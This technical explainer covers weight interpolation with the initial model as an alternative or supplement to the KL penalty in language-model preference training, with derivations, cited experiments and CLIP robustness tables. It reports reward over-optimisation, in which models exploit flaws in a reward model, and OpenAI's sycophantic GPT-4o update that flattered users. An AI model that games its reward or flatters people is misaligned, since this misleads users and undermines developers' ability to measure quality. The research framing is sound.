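# Weight interpolation with the initial model as a control on fine-tuning drift

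## What fine-tuning drift is and how interpolation is used against it

Weight interpolation with the initial model can limit the side effects of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general neural network to a particular purpose. A developer fine-tunes a model, then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning. The averaged model often keeps much of the gain and recovers some of what the training damaged. Developers of language models more commonly limit the damage during training, with a penalty on outputs that stray from those of the starting model. They have to set the strength of that penalty before an expensive training run, but they can average the weights afterward, so it matters whether averaging can replace the penalty or only supplement it.

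### From pre-training to preference training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probabilities depend on its weights, usually billions of numbers. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that the resulting base model continues text but does not follow instructions. Two further stages turn it into an assistant.

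*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of these stages that many later experiments copy. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the team trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate good answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team used rankings from some 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. In the last stage, the SFT model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the SFT model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). "Preference training" is broader and includes methods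 that learn from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Fine-tuning starts from the initial model, with weights θ₀, and ends with the tuned model, with weights θ₁. In preference training, the initial model is usually the SFT checkpoint, the weights saved at the end of supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a rule for producing a response y to a prompt x, so the two models also appear as the policies π₀ and π₁.

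### What a model can lose while its reward rises

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, although some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, so the click-based signal was probably only part of the cause.

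Here the reward stopped tracking the quality it was supposed to measure. Researchers call the score that training maximises the proxy reward, and the quality it stands for the true reward. Over-optimisation means continuing to train after gains in the proxy reward stop improving the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced this effect under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, because an over-optimised model does score better on the reward model, on new prompts as well as old ones.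 The problem is that the reward model is a flawed measure of quality.

Fine-tuning can also weaken skills that the reward was never meant to measure. In preference training, this loss is called the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues saw their models fall behind GPT-3 on reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation, and greatly reduced the losses by mixing further pre-training updates into the last stage. The size of the tax seems to depend on the model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports severe losses in small models, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracks a 3-billion-parameter model through training. As the reward went up, translation and reading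 comprehension declined steadily, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

Fine-tuning can also reduce robustness, meaning accuracy on less familiar inputs for the same task. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports an example with CLIP, a model that can classify pictures without training on the particular task. After further training of its last layer on ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on five test sets of more unusual pictures, including sketches and photographs of sculptures, fell from 73.3% to 71.8%.

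All of these losses tend to grow as the model moves away from its starting point, and "drift" is the general word for that movement. Researchers can measure drift by the loss of benchmark skill, the distance between the initial and fine-tuned weights, or the difference in behaviour between the two models. Developers usually penalise the difference in behaviour.

### KL divergence and the KL penalty

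The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a policy π and the initial policy π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ],

where E is the average over prompts x and over responses y that π itself produces. To estimate it, a developer lets the model in training answer a batch of prompts, computes the probability of each answer under both models, and averages the difference of the logarithms. The result is zero if the models behave identically. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

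Suppose the initial model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. If the tuned model answers "yes" 90% of the time, the KL divergence on that question is about 0.37 nats, and if it always answers "yes", the divergence is still only 0.69 nats. But if the initial model would have answered "yes" once in a thousand times and the tuned model always does, the divergence is 6.9 nats. KL divergence in this direction is therefore large when the tuned model produces outputs that the initial model would hardly ever have produced, and fairly small when the tuned model has simply stopped producing some of the initial model's outputs.

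It also covers only the prompts in the batch. A developer who computes it on chat prompts does not directly measure changes in the model's French. There is evidence that it can still warn of forgetting. Lambert's *Lecture 10* cites an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which KL divergence on the new task closely predicted forgetting of old tasks (R² = 0.96), though they measured the divergence in the opposite direction, from π₀ to π.

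The KL penalty puts this quantity into the training objective. Instead of maximising the expected reward alone, the developer maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the score from the reward model and the coefficient β sets the price of a nat of drift in units of reward. (The objective has an exact solution, the initial policy reweighted towards high-reward responses.) For a single response the sum is simple: the model receives r minus β times the log-ratio of the two probabilities. With β too large, the tuned model hardly moves and learns little. With β too small it can come to exploit the reward model and lose coherence or stray off topic, as *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) describes.

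β has no standard value. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001. The KL divergence in their runs was typically below 100 nats, which made the penalty less than 0.1 units of reward, and they suspected that they didn't need it. Lambert reports that one current open-source training library uses a fixed value of 0.05. The two values are hard to compare because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, which generally differs between reward models.

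### Two ways to set the amount of drift

The developer usually chooses a β, trains, and checks the reward and any losses that matter for the product. If the balance is wrong, the developer trains again from the initial model with another β, so each value requires a full run. Developers can avoid some of these runs by adjusting β during training, or by saving checkpoints and picking an early one. Lambert recalls that the first paper to apply RLHF to language models used a controller that raised or lowered β to hold the KL divergence near a target, although someone still had to choose the target in advance.

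Interpolation turns the order round. The developer trains once, with a weak penalty or none at all, and afterwards forms new models from the two ends of the run:

θ(η) = (1 − η) · θ₀ + η · θ₁.

The mixing coefficient η is the tuned model's share of the average. At η = 0 the formula gives the initial model, and at η = 1 it gives the tuned one. If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after it, then η = 0.3 sets it to 0.23, and every other weight in the network is averaged the same way. The developer computes the average for several values of η, perhaps 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, tests each resulting model, and keeps the one with the best balance. This sweep needs no further training. The chosen model is the same size as the original, so it takes no more computation to run.

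Wortsman and colleagues introduced the procedure for image models as WiSE-FT. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) later applied it to language-model policies and called it linear interpolation towards initialization (LITI). Performance often stays high along the straight line between the weights of two networks that share part of their training history, as an initial model and its fine-tuned version do. This finding is known as linear mode connectivity. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and Wortsman and colleagues point out that averaging all the layers of two networks without this shared history typically gives a network no more accurate than one with random weights.

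### How to read a plot of reward against drift

To compare the two controls, researchers plot reward on the vertical axis against KL divergence from the initial model on the horizontal one. The initial model sits at the left edge, at zero. A good model lies towards the top left, with much reward for little drift. A series of penalised runs with different β gives one set of points, and a sweep over η gives another, which begins at the initial model and ends at the tuned one. The best reward that a method reaches at each level of drift is its frontier. One frontier beats another if it lies above it, and two frontiers can cross, in which case the better method depends on how much drift the developer can accept. (Plots in the image literature have accuracy on both axes, and there the best models lie towards the top right.)

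Comparing a single model from each method often does not show which method is better. Suppose a penalised model earns a reward of 2.0 at 20 nats and an interpolated one earns 1.5 at 10 nats. The penalised model has more reward, but it has also drifted further. Dividing reward by nats does not settle the comparison, because that ratio can favour the model with less drift even when both come from the same training run. Bai and colleagues found that for much of a run, reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. On such a curve, a model with half the drift keeps about 71% of the reward, so an interpolated model with half the drift has to keep more than that to be better than an early checkpoint of the same run.

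Even a clear win on such a plot may not mean better quality, because the reward on the vertical axis is normally the proxy. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to their runs, the models reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the frontier for the gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early, although they warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. They also advised against using KL divergence to compare how far different algorithms have optimised. With best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, quality improves and later declines at a far lower KL divergence than with reinforcement learning. Interpolation and penalised training are also different procedures, so equal KL divergence may not mean equal damage. It would therefore be useful to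 make the same comparison with lost skills, or an independent measure of quality, on one of the axes.

### Replacement or supplement

The two controls differ mainly in when they act. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has sampled itself. A KL penalty changes the score of those answers during training, which changes the next update and so the answers the model goes on to explore. Interpolation acts only on the finished weights. If a run without a penalty has spent most of its steps exploiting a flaw in the reward model, or has collapsed onto a few stock answers, the developer can move the weights back along the line towards θ₀, but there may be no point on it that resembles what a run with a penalty would have found. However, a penalty also discourages answers that are both unusual and good. Ramé and colleagues make this criticism of penalties tied to the SFT model,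 which they think can keep the model from reaching a higher reward.

Much of the published work uses interpolation and a penalty together. Ramé and colleagues train with a KL penalty whose reference model is updated during training, and interpolate afterwards. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes training in several rounds, where interpolation produces the starting point of each round and a KL penalty then keeps the policy near it. Good results from such combinations do not show how well interpolation would work alone. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) found that a single merge of the SFT and RLHF models eased the alignment tax but also lost a substantial part of the gain from preference training. It proposes merging at every training step instead, so that merging, like a penalty, influences what the model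 learns.

Interpolation could replace the KL penalty only if a sweep over η from one unpenalised run matched the frontier of reward against drift from a series of penalised runs, at least over the range of drift that developers care about. The requirement for a useful supplement is much weaker: interpolating a penalised model would have to give more reward than a larger β would have given at the same drift. Mathematical analysis can show when the two controls should agree. Comparing them further requires experiments that plot both curves for the same model and reward, measure drift as lost skill as well as KL divergence, and judge quality with an evaluator that was not used in training.

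Some developers have already dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large language models from 2026, were trained without it. In a recipe he worked on for training agents, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version removed it by setting β to zero. The question for models like these is whether interpolation can restore what training without the penalty has damaged.

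## Theory: when interpolation acts like a stronger KL penalty

Under ideal conditions, interpolating with the initial model gives exactly the policy that training with a larger β would have given. For the exact solution of the penalised objective, mixing two policies has the same effect as changing β. Averaging weights is roughly the same as mixing policies, but this approximation can fail.

### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

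If training could set the probability of every response freely, the policy that maximises the penalised objective, E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), would be

π₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Each response keeps its initial probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When β is 0.25, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability by about 55 relative to the others. When β is 0.5, the factor is only about 7.

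A short rearrangement shows why no other policy does better. For any policy π, the penalised objective equals

β · E[ log Z(x) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₁).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π₁ and negative otherwise, so π₁ is the only maximum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same solution for rewards from human preferences and rewards from checking an answer. It also treats the formula as a form of Bayesian updating, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as evidence.

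Computing this policy directly is infeasible because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Algorithms such as PPO instead adjust a network's weights to bring its policy closer to this one, and usually don't reach it. "Optimum" here means the ideal policy, which may differ from the one a training run produces.

### Mixing two policies changes β

Suppose a developer has both π₀ and the optimum π₁. For every response, the developer raises the two probabilities to the powers 1 − η and η, multiplies them, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

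π_η(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1−η) · π₁(y|x)^η.

This is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Substituting the formula for π₁ gives

π_η(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( η · r(x, y) / β ).

This is the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with β/η in place of β. Mixing with η = 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the penalty, and mixing with η = 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying it by ten. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* proves this equivalence and uses it to try out values of β without retraining.

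*DreOPD* (2026), a paper on generative models that use flow matching, proves that mixing any two optima for the same reward and initial model gives a third, so neither of the mixed models has to be the initial model. For example, an equal mixture of the optima for β and 2β is the optimum for 4β/3.

In an invented example of this trade-off, a model can give three answers to a question: a plain one, a good one, and one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The initial model gives them with probabilities 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The developer trains to the exact optimum with β = 0.25, then mixes the result with the initial model.

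| η | Equivalent β | Plain | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | KL (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 59% | 40% | 1% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 34% | 62% | 4% | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 14% | 72% | 13% | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1% | 42% | 57% | 1.56 | 2.28 | −0.15 |

The tuned model exploits the flaw more than half the time, and its true reward is lower than the initial model's. An equal mixture of the two models exploits the flaw 13% of the time and gives the good answer more often than either model. The best true reward from interpolating between them is about 0.62, near η = 0.4. A policy trained on the true reward could have reached about 0.90 at a KL divergence of 0.56 nats, which is roughly the drift of the equal mixture. Retraining with a larger β would not have closed that gap, since it would have produced the same policies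 as mixing.

### How much reward a nat of drift can buy

As η falls in this example, the KL divergence falls faster than the gain in proxy reward over the initial model. Lowering η from 1 to 0.5 halves the gain, from 1.14 to 0.57, but cuts the KL divergence by three quarters.

Each additional nat of drift adds less reward the further a policy has moved from the initial model. At the optimum for a given KL penalty, the reward gained from one more nat of drift equals the penalty on it. For the mixture π_η the penalty is β/η, so one more nat adds about β/η units of reward. At η = 1 in the example, that is 0.25 units, and giving up 0.1 units of reward saves about 0.4 nats. At η = 0.25, one more nat adds a full unit, so giving up the same 0.1 units saves only 0.1 nats. The last part of the training run added little reward for its drift, and interpolation undoes that part first.

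For small movements away from π₀, the gain in reward is roughly proportional to η and the KL divergence to η². Reward therefore grows with the square root of KL divergence, as Bai and colleagues saw for much of their training runs. In the ideal case, a sweep over β traces the same curve, with more reward gained per unit of KL divergence at the start than at the end, so this relationship does not favour interpolation over the penalty.

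No policy can lie above that curve. If a policy had the same KL divergence as the optimum for a given β but a higher reward, its penalised objective would also be higher, which contradicts the definition of the optimum. So if training found the exact optimum for each β, interpolation could at best match the frontier of penalised runs.

Real training runs fall short of the optimum for the KL-penalised objective because they sample a limited number of answers, use noisy gradients, and stop when the budget runs out. Interpolated models can therefore beat them on reward at equal KL divergence, as Ramé and colleagues found against the checkpoints of their own runs, but this means that those checkpoints were not optimal. The choice of penalised models also matters. A checkpoint from the middle of a run with a small β is generally not the optimum for any larger β, so it is easier to beat than a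 model trained to convergence with that larger β.

The limit applies only to the training reward and to KL divergence on the training prompts, so it does not rule out differences in true reward or lost skills.

### From mixed policies to averaged weights

Weight interpolation mixes two models' parameters rather than their probabilities, but the two operations are linked through the logits, the raw scores that a language model computes for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and rescaling the results. Because of the exponential, averaging two models' logits gives the geometric mixture of their next-token probabilities.

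Averaging the weights exactly averages the logits if each logit is a linear function of the weights. This holds in the simple case where fine-tuning changes only a linear last layer, as in the CLIP example of Wortsman and colleagues. Both models then pass the same internal features h to that layer. The logits are W₀h for the initial model and W₁h for the tuned one, and the averaged layer produces (1 − η)W₀h + ηW₁h.

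When training changes every layer, linearity is an approximation. Ramé and colleagues assume that the tuned model's outputs are close to a first-order expansion around the initial weights:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x, θ₀).

In this approximation, moving a fraction η of the way from θ₀ to θ₁ moves each output the same fraction of the way. They justify it partly by the small size of the changes, since the weight vectors before and after fine-tuning had nearly the same length and direction in their experiments. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) points to a similar explanation, the theory of "lazy training", which describes networks that stay close to their linear approximation as they learn. Closeness in weight space is only indirect evidence, though, because a change that is tiny relative to the weights can still alter the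 outputs a lot.

The error depends on how much the logits curve along the line between the two models. If a logit has a constant second derivative c along that line, the averaged model's logit differs from the average of the two models' logits by c · η(1 − η)/2. This error is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. If fine-tuning moves twice as far in the same direction, c is four times as large. A short, heavily penalised run is therefore more likely to fit the theory than a long run without a penalty, although a developer would most want a substitute for the penalty in the long run.

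Ramé and colleagues use the linear assumption to prove that averaging lowers KL divergence. Their lemma states that

KL(π_η ‖ π₀) ≤ η · KL(π₁ ‖ π₀).

In words, a model halfway along the line has at most half the drift. They also prove a matching result for the average of two tuned models. However, the proof assumes that the probabilities are linear in the weights, so that the averaged model gives each answer the average of its two probabilities. It then uses the convexity of KL divergence. If the logits are linear instead, the bound can fail. For example, a model that answers "yes" half the time before training and 99.9% of the time afterwards has drifted by 0.69 nats. Averaging the two probabilities gives 75% "yes" and a drift of 0.13 nats. Averaging the logits gives 97% and 0.56 nats, which is far more than half the original drift.

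Under linear logits, the weaker claim that the KL divergence never rises as η falls still holds. In the experiments of Ramé and colleagues, the measured KL divergence was convex in η, as the lemma implies, but almost linear.

They assume, based on their experiments, that an interpolated model earns at least the corresponding weighted average of the two models' rewards. Together with the lemma, this implies that on a plot of reward against KL divergence, interpolated models lie on or above the straight line joining the initial and tuned models. The frontier of exact penalised optima also lies above this line, so the result can't show which control is better.

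### Why mixing token by token is not the same as mixing answers

The argument has another gap, which would remain even if the logits were perfectly linear. The equivalence with β/η holds for whole responses, but averaging logits mixes the two models separately at each token.

Suppose both models begin an answer with "Yes" or "No" equally often. After "Yes" they continue identically. After "No", the initial model gives reason A 90% of the time and reason B 10% of the time, and the tuned model does the reverse. With η = 0.5, mixing at each token still produces "No" half the time, because both models give it that probability. The mixture over whole answers produces "No" only 37.5% of the time, because it favours answers that are likely under both models, and no complete answer beginning with "No" is. Mixing token by token cannot take this into account when choosing the first word, because the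 models differ only in what follows.

Multiplying the log-ratios between π₁ and π₀ by η does not account for how a stronger penalty would change the model's later choices. *D²-OPD* (2026) uses the fact that, for an exact optimum, the log-ratio at a single token is tied to a "Q-function" from reinforcement learning, which estimates the penalised reward still to come if the model chooses that token. The tuned model's token probabilities therefore already reflect future reward, but that estimate assumes the model will keep following the policy for the original β. With a stronger penalty, the model would choose differently later, which would also change the value of the current token.

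*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) shows that mixing logits gives the exact solution when the text so far is fixed and the log-ratio for the next token is the whole reward. For entire answers, mixing logits is an approximation, and its quality depends on how later differences between the models' predictions relate to the tokens generated earlier.

### Linear mode connectivity and the test for a barrier

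Interpolation can be useful even when it does not match a penalised optimum. At a minimum, the models between θ₀ and θ₁ must still work, a property called linear mode connectivity.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) measures it with an "error barrier", the rise in error along the straight line between two networks. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. Later papers often replace the error with the loss, the score that training is meant to lower. Several of them, including *Model Merging* (2026), define the barrier for two networks with about the same loss and compare the worst point on the line with the average of the two ends.

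That version misleads when one end is much better than the other, as the tuned model normally is on its own task. If the initial model has a loss of 2 and the tuned model a loss of 1, their average is 1.5, and the initial model itself would count as a barrier of 0.5. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) gives a definition that avoids the problem. Written with η, it is

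barrier = max over η of [ L(θ(η)) − (1 − η) · L(θ₀) − η · L(θ₁) ],

where L is the loss. It compares each interpolated model with the point at the same position on a straight line between the two losses. In the example, a halfway model with a loss of 1.4 is better than the 1.5 on that line, and a halfway model with a loss of 3 is a clear barrier.

To run the test, a developer evaluates interpolated models on examples outside the training data. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) sampled 20 evenly spaced points on the line and recorded the largest rise in error. A coarser grid that includes η = 0.5 is often enough for a first look, since barriers are typically highest in the middle. The developer should then compare the result with the evaluation noise. *Simultaneous linear connectivity* notes that researchers usually set the threshold at about that level.

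An initial model and its tuned version tend to pass because they share their history. Two networks trained separately can store the same feature in different neurons, so averaging them combines unrelated neurons. *BUMP* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers reordered the neurons of one network to match the other and found no barrier between them. Fine-tuning begins with the neurons already matched. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* reviews research finding that wider networks have lower barriers and deeper networks have higher ones.

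The absence of a loss barrier is only weak evidence that the logits change linearly between θ₀ and θ₁, as the derivation requires. The loss can fall smoothly while the logits change nonlinearly, and then the halfway model works well without resembling a model trained at 2β. A more direct test would compare the weight-averaged model's token probabilities with those obtained by averaging the two models' logits. A barrier test also covers only the data the developer chose, so a smooth path on chat prompts is little evidence of a smooth path on arithmetic.

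### Mixed logits compared with retrained models

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* tests the β/η equivalence for mixed logits. Its method, DeRa, runs the initial and tuned models side by side, averages their logits at each token, and samples from the result. The team compared these mixtures with separate models trained from scratch at the corresponding values of β.

In the simplest experiment, the team trained a small model to summarise news articles, using β = 0.1 and a reward that depended only on whether the summary had an acceptable length. The mixtures earned about the same length reward as the retrained models and produced a similar spread of lengths. As the length reward rose, a larger model acting as judge rated summaries from both the mixtures and the retrained models as worse, so mixing had reproduced the over-optimisation along with the intended effect.

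A more realistic experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model the team trained on human comparisons. Starting again from β = 0.1, the team tried values of η from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. On 1,000 test posts, the judge's preferences for the mixtures generally matched those for the retrained models, including for η above 1. Both sets of models showed that the original penalty had been too strong. Another model was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. The results for its mixtures suggested that the penalty should be stronger instead.

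Mixtures and retrained models agreed less closely on another measure, how often a model gives the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability than the rejected one. They were close at small η, but the gap widened as η increased, as one would expect outside the range between the two models being mixed. The judge's verdicts support using mixtures to find a promising β, but they are too coarse to show that a mixture and a retrained model have the same distribution of answers.

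The team also used the method in that way on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. At η = 0.5, the mixture's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, was still close to its peak, so the team chose β = 0.2 and retrained the model. Retraining lowered the MT-Bench score only from 7.37 to 7.23 and raised accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 12.7% to 30.0%, not far below the initial model's 36.5%.

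Mixing logits roughly doubles the time and memory needed to produce an answer. Averaging weights avoids this, and the team tried it with Zephyr too. It worked, but it performed worse than mixing logits, a direct sign that the linear approximation was imperfect for an ordinary chat model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) proposes avoiding the extra time and memory by training a single model to imitate the mixture, but this requires another training run.

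Mixing can also happen during training. *LAPO* (2026) averages the logits of the model being trained with the frozen logits of a reference model, and uses the combined policy in the updates instead of a KL penalty. The paper argues that a penalty keeps pulling the trained model towards the reference, so the reference's limitations constrain later updates. In LAPO, the reference stays in the average, but the trained part can move away from it.

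### Every tuned model has an implicit reward

The derivation so far has needed a tuned model that is the exact optimum for a known reward. A model trained without a penalty is obviously not that. But one can work backwards from any tuned model and define an implicit reward:

r̂(x, y) = log π₁(y|x) − log π₀(y|x).

Then π₁ = π₀ · exp(r̂), the formula for the optimum with β = 1. This only requires the initial model to give nonzero probability to everything the tuned model might write, and language models with a softmax do. So every tuned model is the optimum for its own implicit reward, however the developer trained it, and mixing it with π₀ is equivalent to a stronger KL penalty on that reward.

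This makes the equivalence more general but less reassuring, because the implicit reward contains everything that training changed, including better answers, exploits, a habit of writing at length and forgotten facts. Interpolation multiplies all of it by η. In the example with three answers, the implicit rewards of plain, good and exploit are about −3.96, 0.04 and 4.04. Training favoured good over plain by exactly as much as it favoured exploit over good, and every mixture keeps those two preferences equal.

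A smaller η helps anyway, because the exploit started at 1% and training had to strengthen it a lot to make it common. Exploits that the initial model rarely produced shrink quickly as η falls. A fault that the initial model already had, and that training strengthened a little, shrinks about as slowly as the improvements do.

No choice of η can add an improvement that fine-tuning didn't produce. But interpolation has an advantage over a KL penalty, which acts on the training prompts and limits changes elsewhere only indirectly. Averaging weights moves the model back towards π₀ on every prompt, including prompts in French or questions about mathematics that never appeared in preference training. If the linear approximation holds on those prompts too, interpolation undoes part of the damage even if the developer doesn't know which prompts are affected. Lin and colleagues offer another explanation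 for recovered skills, which is that averaging combines different features the two models have learned.

Researchers have started to use the implicit reward deliberately in distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) shows that this amounts to KL-penalised reinforcement learning on the teacher's implicit reward, and introduces a factor that multiplies the reward as η does. A factor below 1 sets the student's target between a reference model and the teacher, and a factor above 1 sets it beyond the teacher. When the teacher is larger than the student, the paper recommends using the model from which the teacher's reinforcement learning began as the reference, because otherwise the log-ratio also includes differences that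 this training did not cause.

*REOPD* (2026) replaces the practice of using the same multiplier everywhere with a bounded multiplier that depends on the data, because a fixed multiplier above 1 can amplify extreme peaks in the implicit reward. Weight interpolation with a single η has no such safeguard.

### Going beyond the tuned model

The formula also allows values of η above 1, which continue along the same line past the tuned model. In the ideal case, they act like a weaker penalty, so η = 1.5 corresponds to β/1.5.

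In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this with the weights of twelve open language models of 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. The models had been trained with DPO or reinforcement learning, and their SFT checkpoints were public. For each model, the team tested η from 1.1 to 1.5 and kept the value that scored best with a reward model not used in the original training. All twelve improved on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a GPT-4 baseline.

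The gains suggest that the original runs had stopped short of the best point on the line, perhaps because of the KL penalty. But some of the improvement probably came from longer answers. The AlpacaEval judge tends to score these higher, so the benchmark also reports a length-corrected win rate. InternLM2-20B had the largest gain in the ordinary win rate, 10.1 percentage points, but its corrected gain was 2.4. The largest corrected gain was 4.5 points, for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2.

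Controlled runs on a Zephyr model showed more clearly what extrapolation amplifies. Zheng and colleagues trained the same SFT checkpoint with DPO on different shares of a preference dataset and then extrapolated. With 20% of the data, extrapolation raised the corrected win rate from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the 17.3% of the model trained on all the data. With 40%, it raised the rate only from 14.6% to 16.6%. A small step past η = 1 made the 40% model's answers much longer, without a lasting gain in reward. The team suspects this model had learned length as a shortcut, since the preferred answers in the dataset were longer on average (319 tokens against 277). As the implicit-reward argument predicts, the step amplified an unwanted habit along with the improvement. However, the model trained on all the data gained slightly more from extrapolation than the one trained on 40%.

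With DeRa at η = 2, a model tasked with rewriting lists of arguments without inventing new ones invented fewer. At η = 5, it copied the arguments word for word and its text began to break down.

The effect of extrapolation also depends on the starting model. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, extrapolating from a pre-trained base model through its SFT version made results worse, probably because SFT does not optimize for human preference. Extrapolation also did not help pairs of models that developers had apparently tuned separately from the same base, and the model extrapolated from a pair with different bases collapsed.

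## Experiments with image classifiers

Interpolation with the initial model began in image classification. Wortsman and colleagues developed WiSE-FT in 2021 because fine-tuning made CLIP better at its target task but worse at recognising the same objects in unfamiliar pictures. They also compared interpolation with penalties, lower learning rates and early stopping, so their paper is the closest supervised counterpart to a comparison with the KL penalty.

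### Zero-shot CLIP and effective robustness

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector and one that does the same for a caption. Training on picture-caption pairs from the web teaches them to give matching pairs similar vectors. To classify a picture, the developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the class whose caption vector is most similar to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples for the classes. The caption vectors also serve as the last layer of an ordinary classifier, and fine-tuning starts from that classifier. Interpolation depends on this starting point because the model at η = 0 must already be able to do the task.

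The main experiments fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. ImageNet's own test pictures are the reference set. Five other test sets show ImageNet classes under different conditions, or "shifts". ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected version of the original test set, ImageNet-R contains art and sculptures, and ImageNet Sketch contains sketches. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that an older network misclassified.

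Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the shifted sets too. To separate robustness from this general improvement, earlier researchers fitted a curve b that predicts a model's shifted accuracy from its reference accuracy, using models without CLIP's broad pre-training. Effective robustness is the accuracy above that prediction:

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − b(Acc_ref(f)).

If models that score 80% on ImageNet typically score 60% on a shifted set, a model that scores 80% and 68% has an effective robustness of 8 points. Zero-shot CLIP was the first model with a large positive value across these shifted sets. But a model can also raise its effective robustness by getting worse on both sets, as long as its ImageNet accuracy falls enough. So in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) count a method as an improvement only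 if accuracy under shift also rises.

### What interpolation gained

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model in two ways, by training all its layers and by training only the last one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Zero-shot (η = 0) | All layers tuned (η = 1) | All layers, η = 0.5 | Last layer tuned (η = 1) | Last layer, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
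| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 | 58.7 | 63.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 | 67.2 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| Average of five shifts | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.9 |

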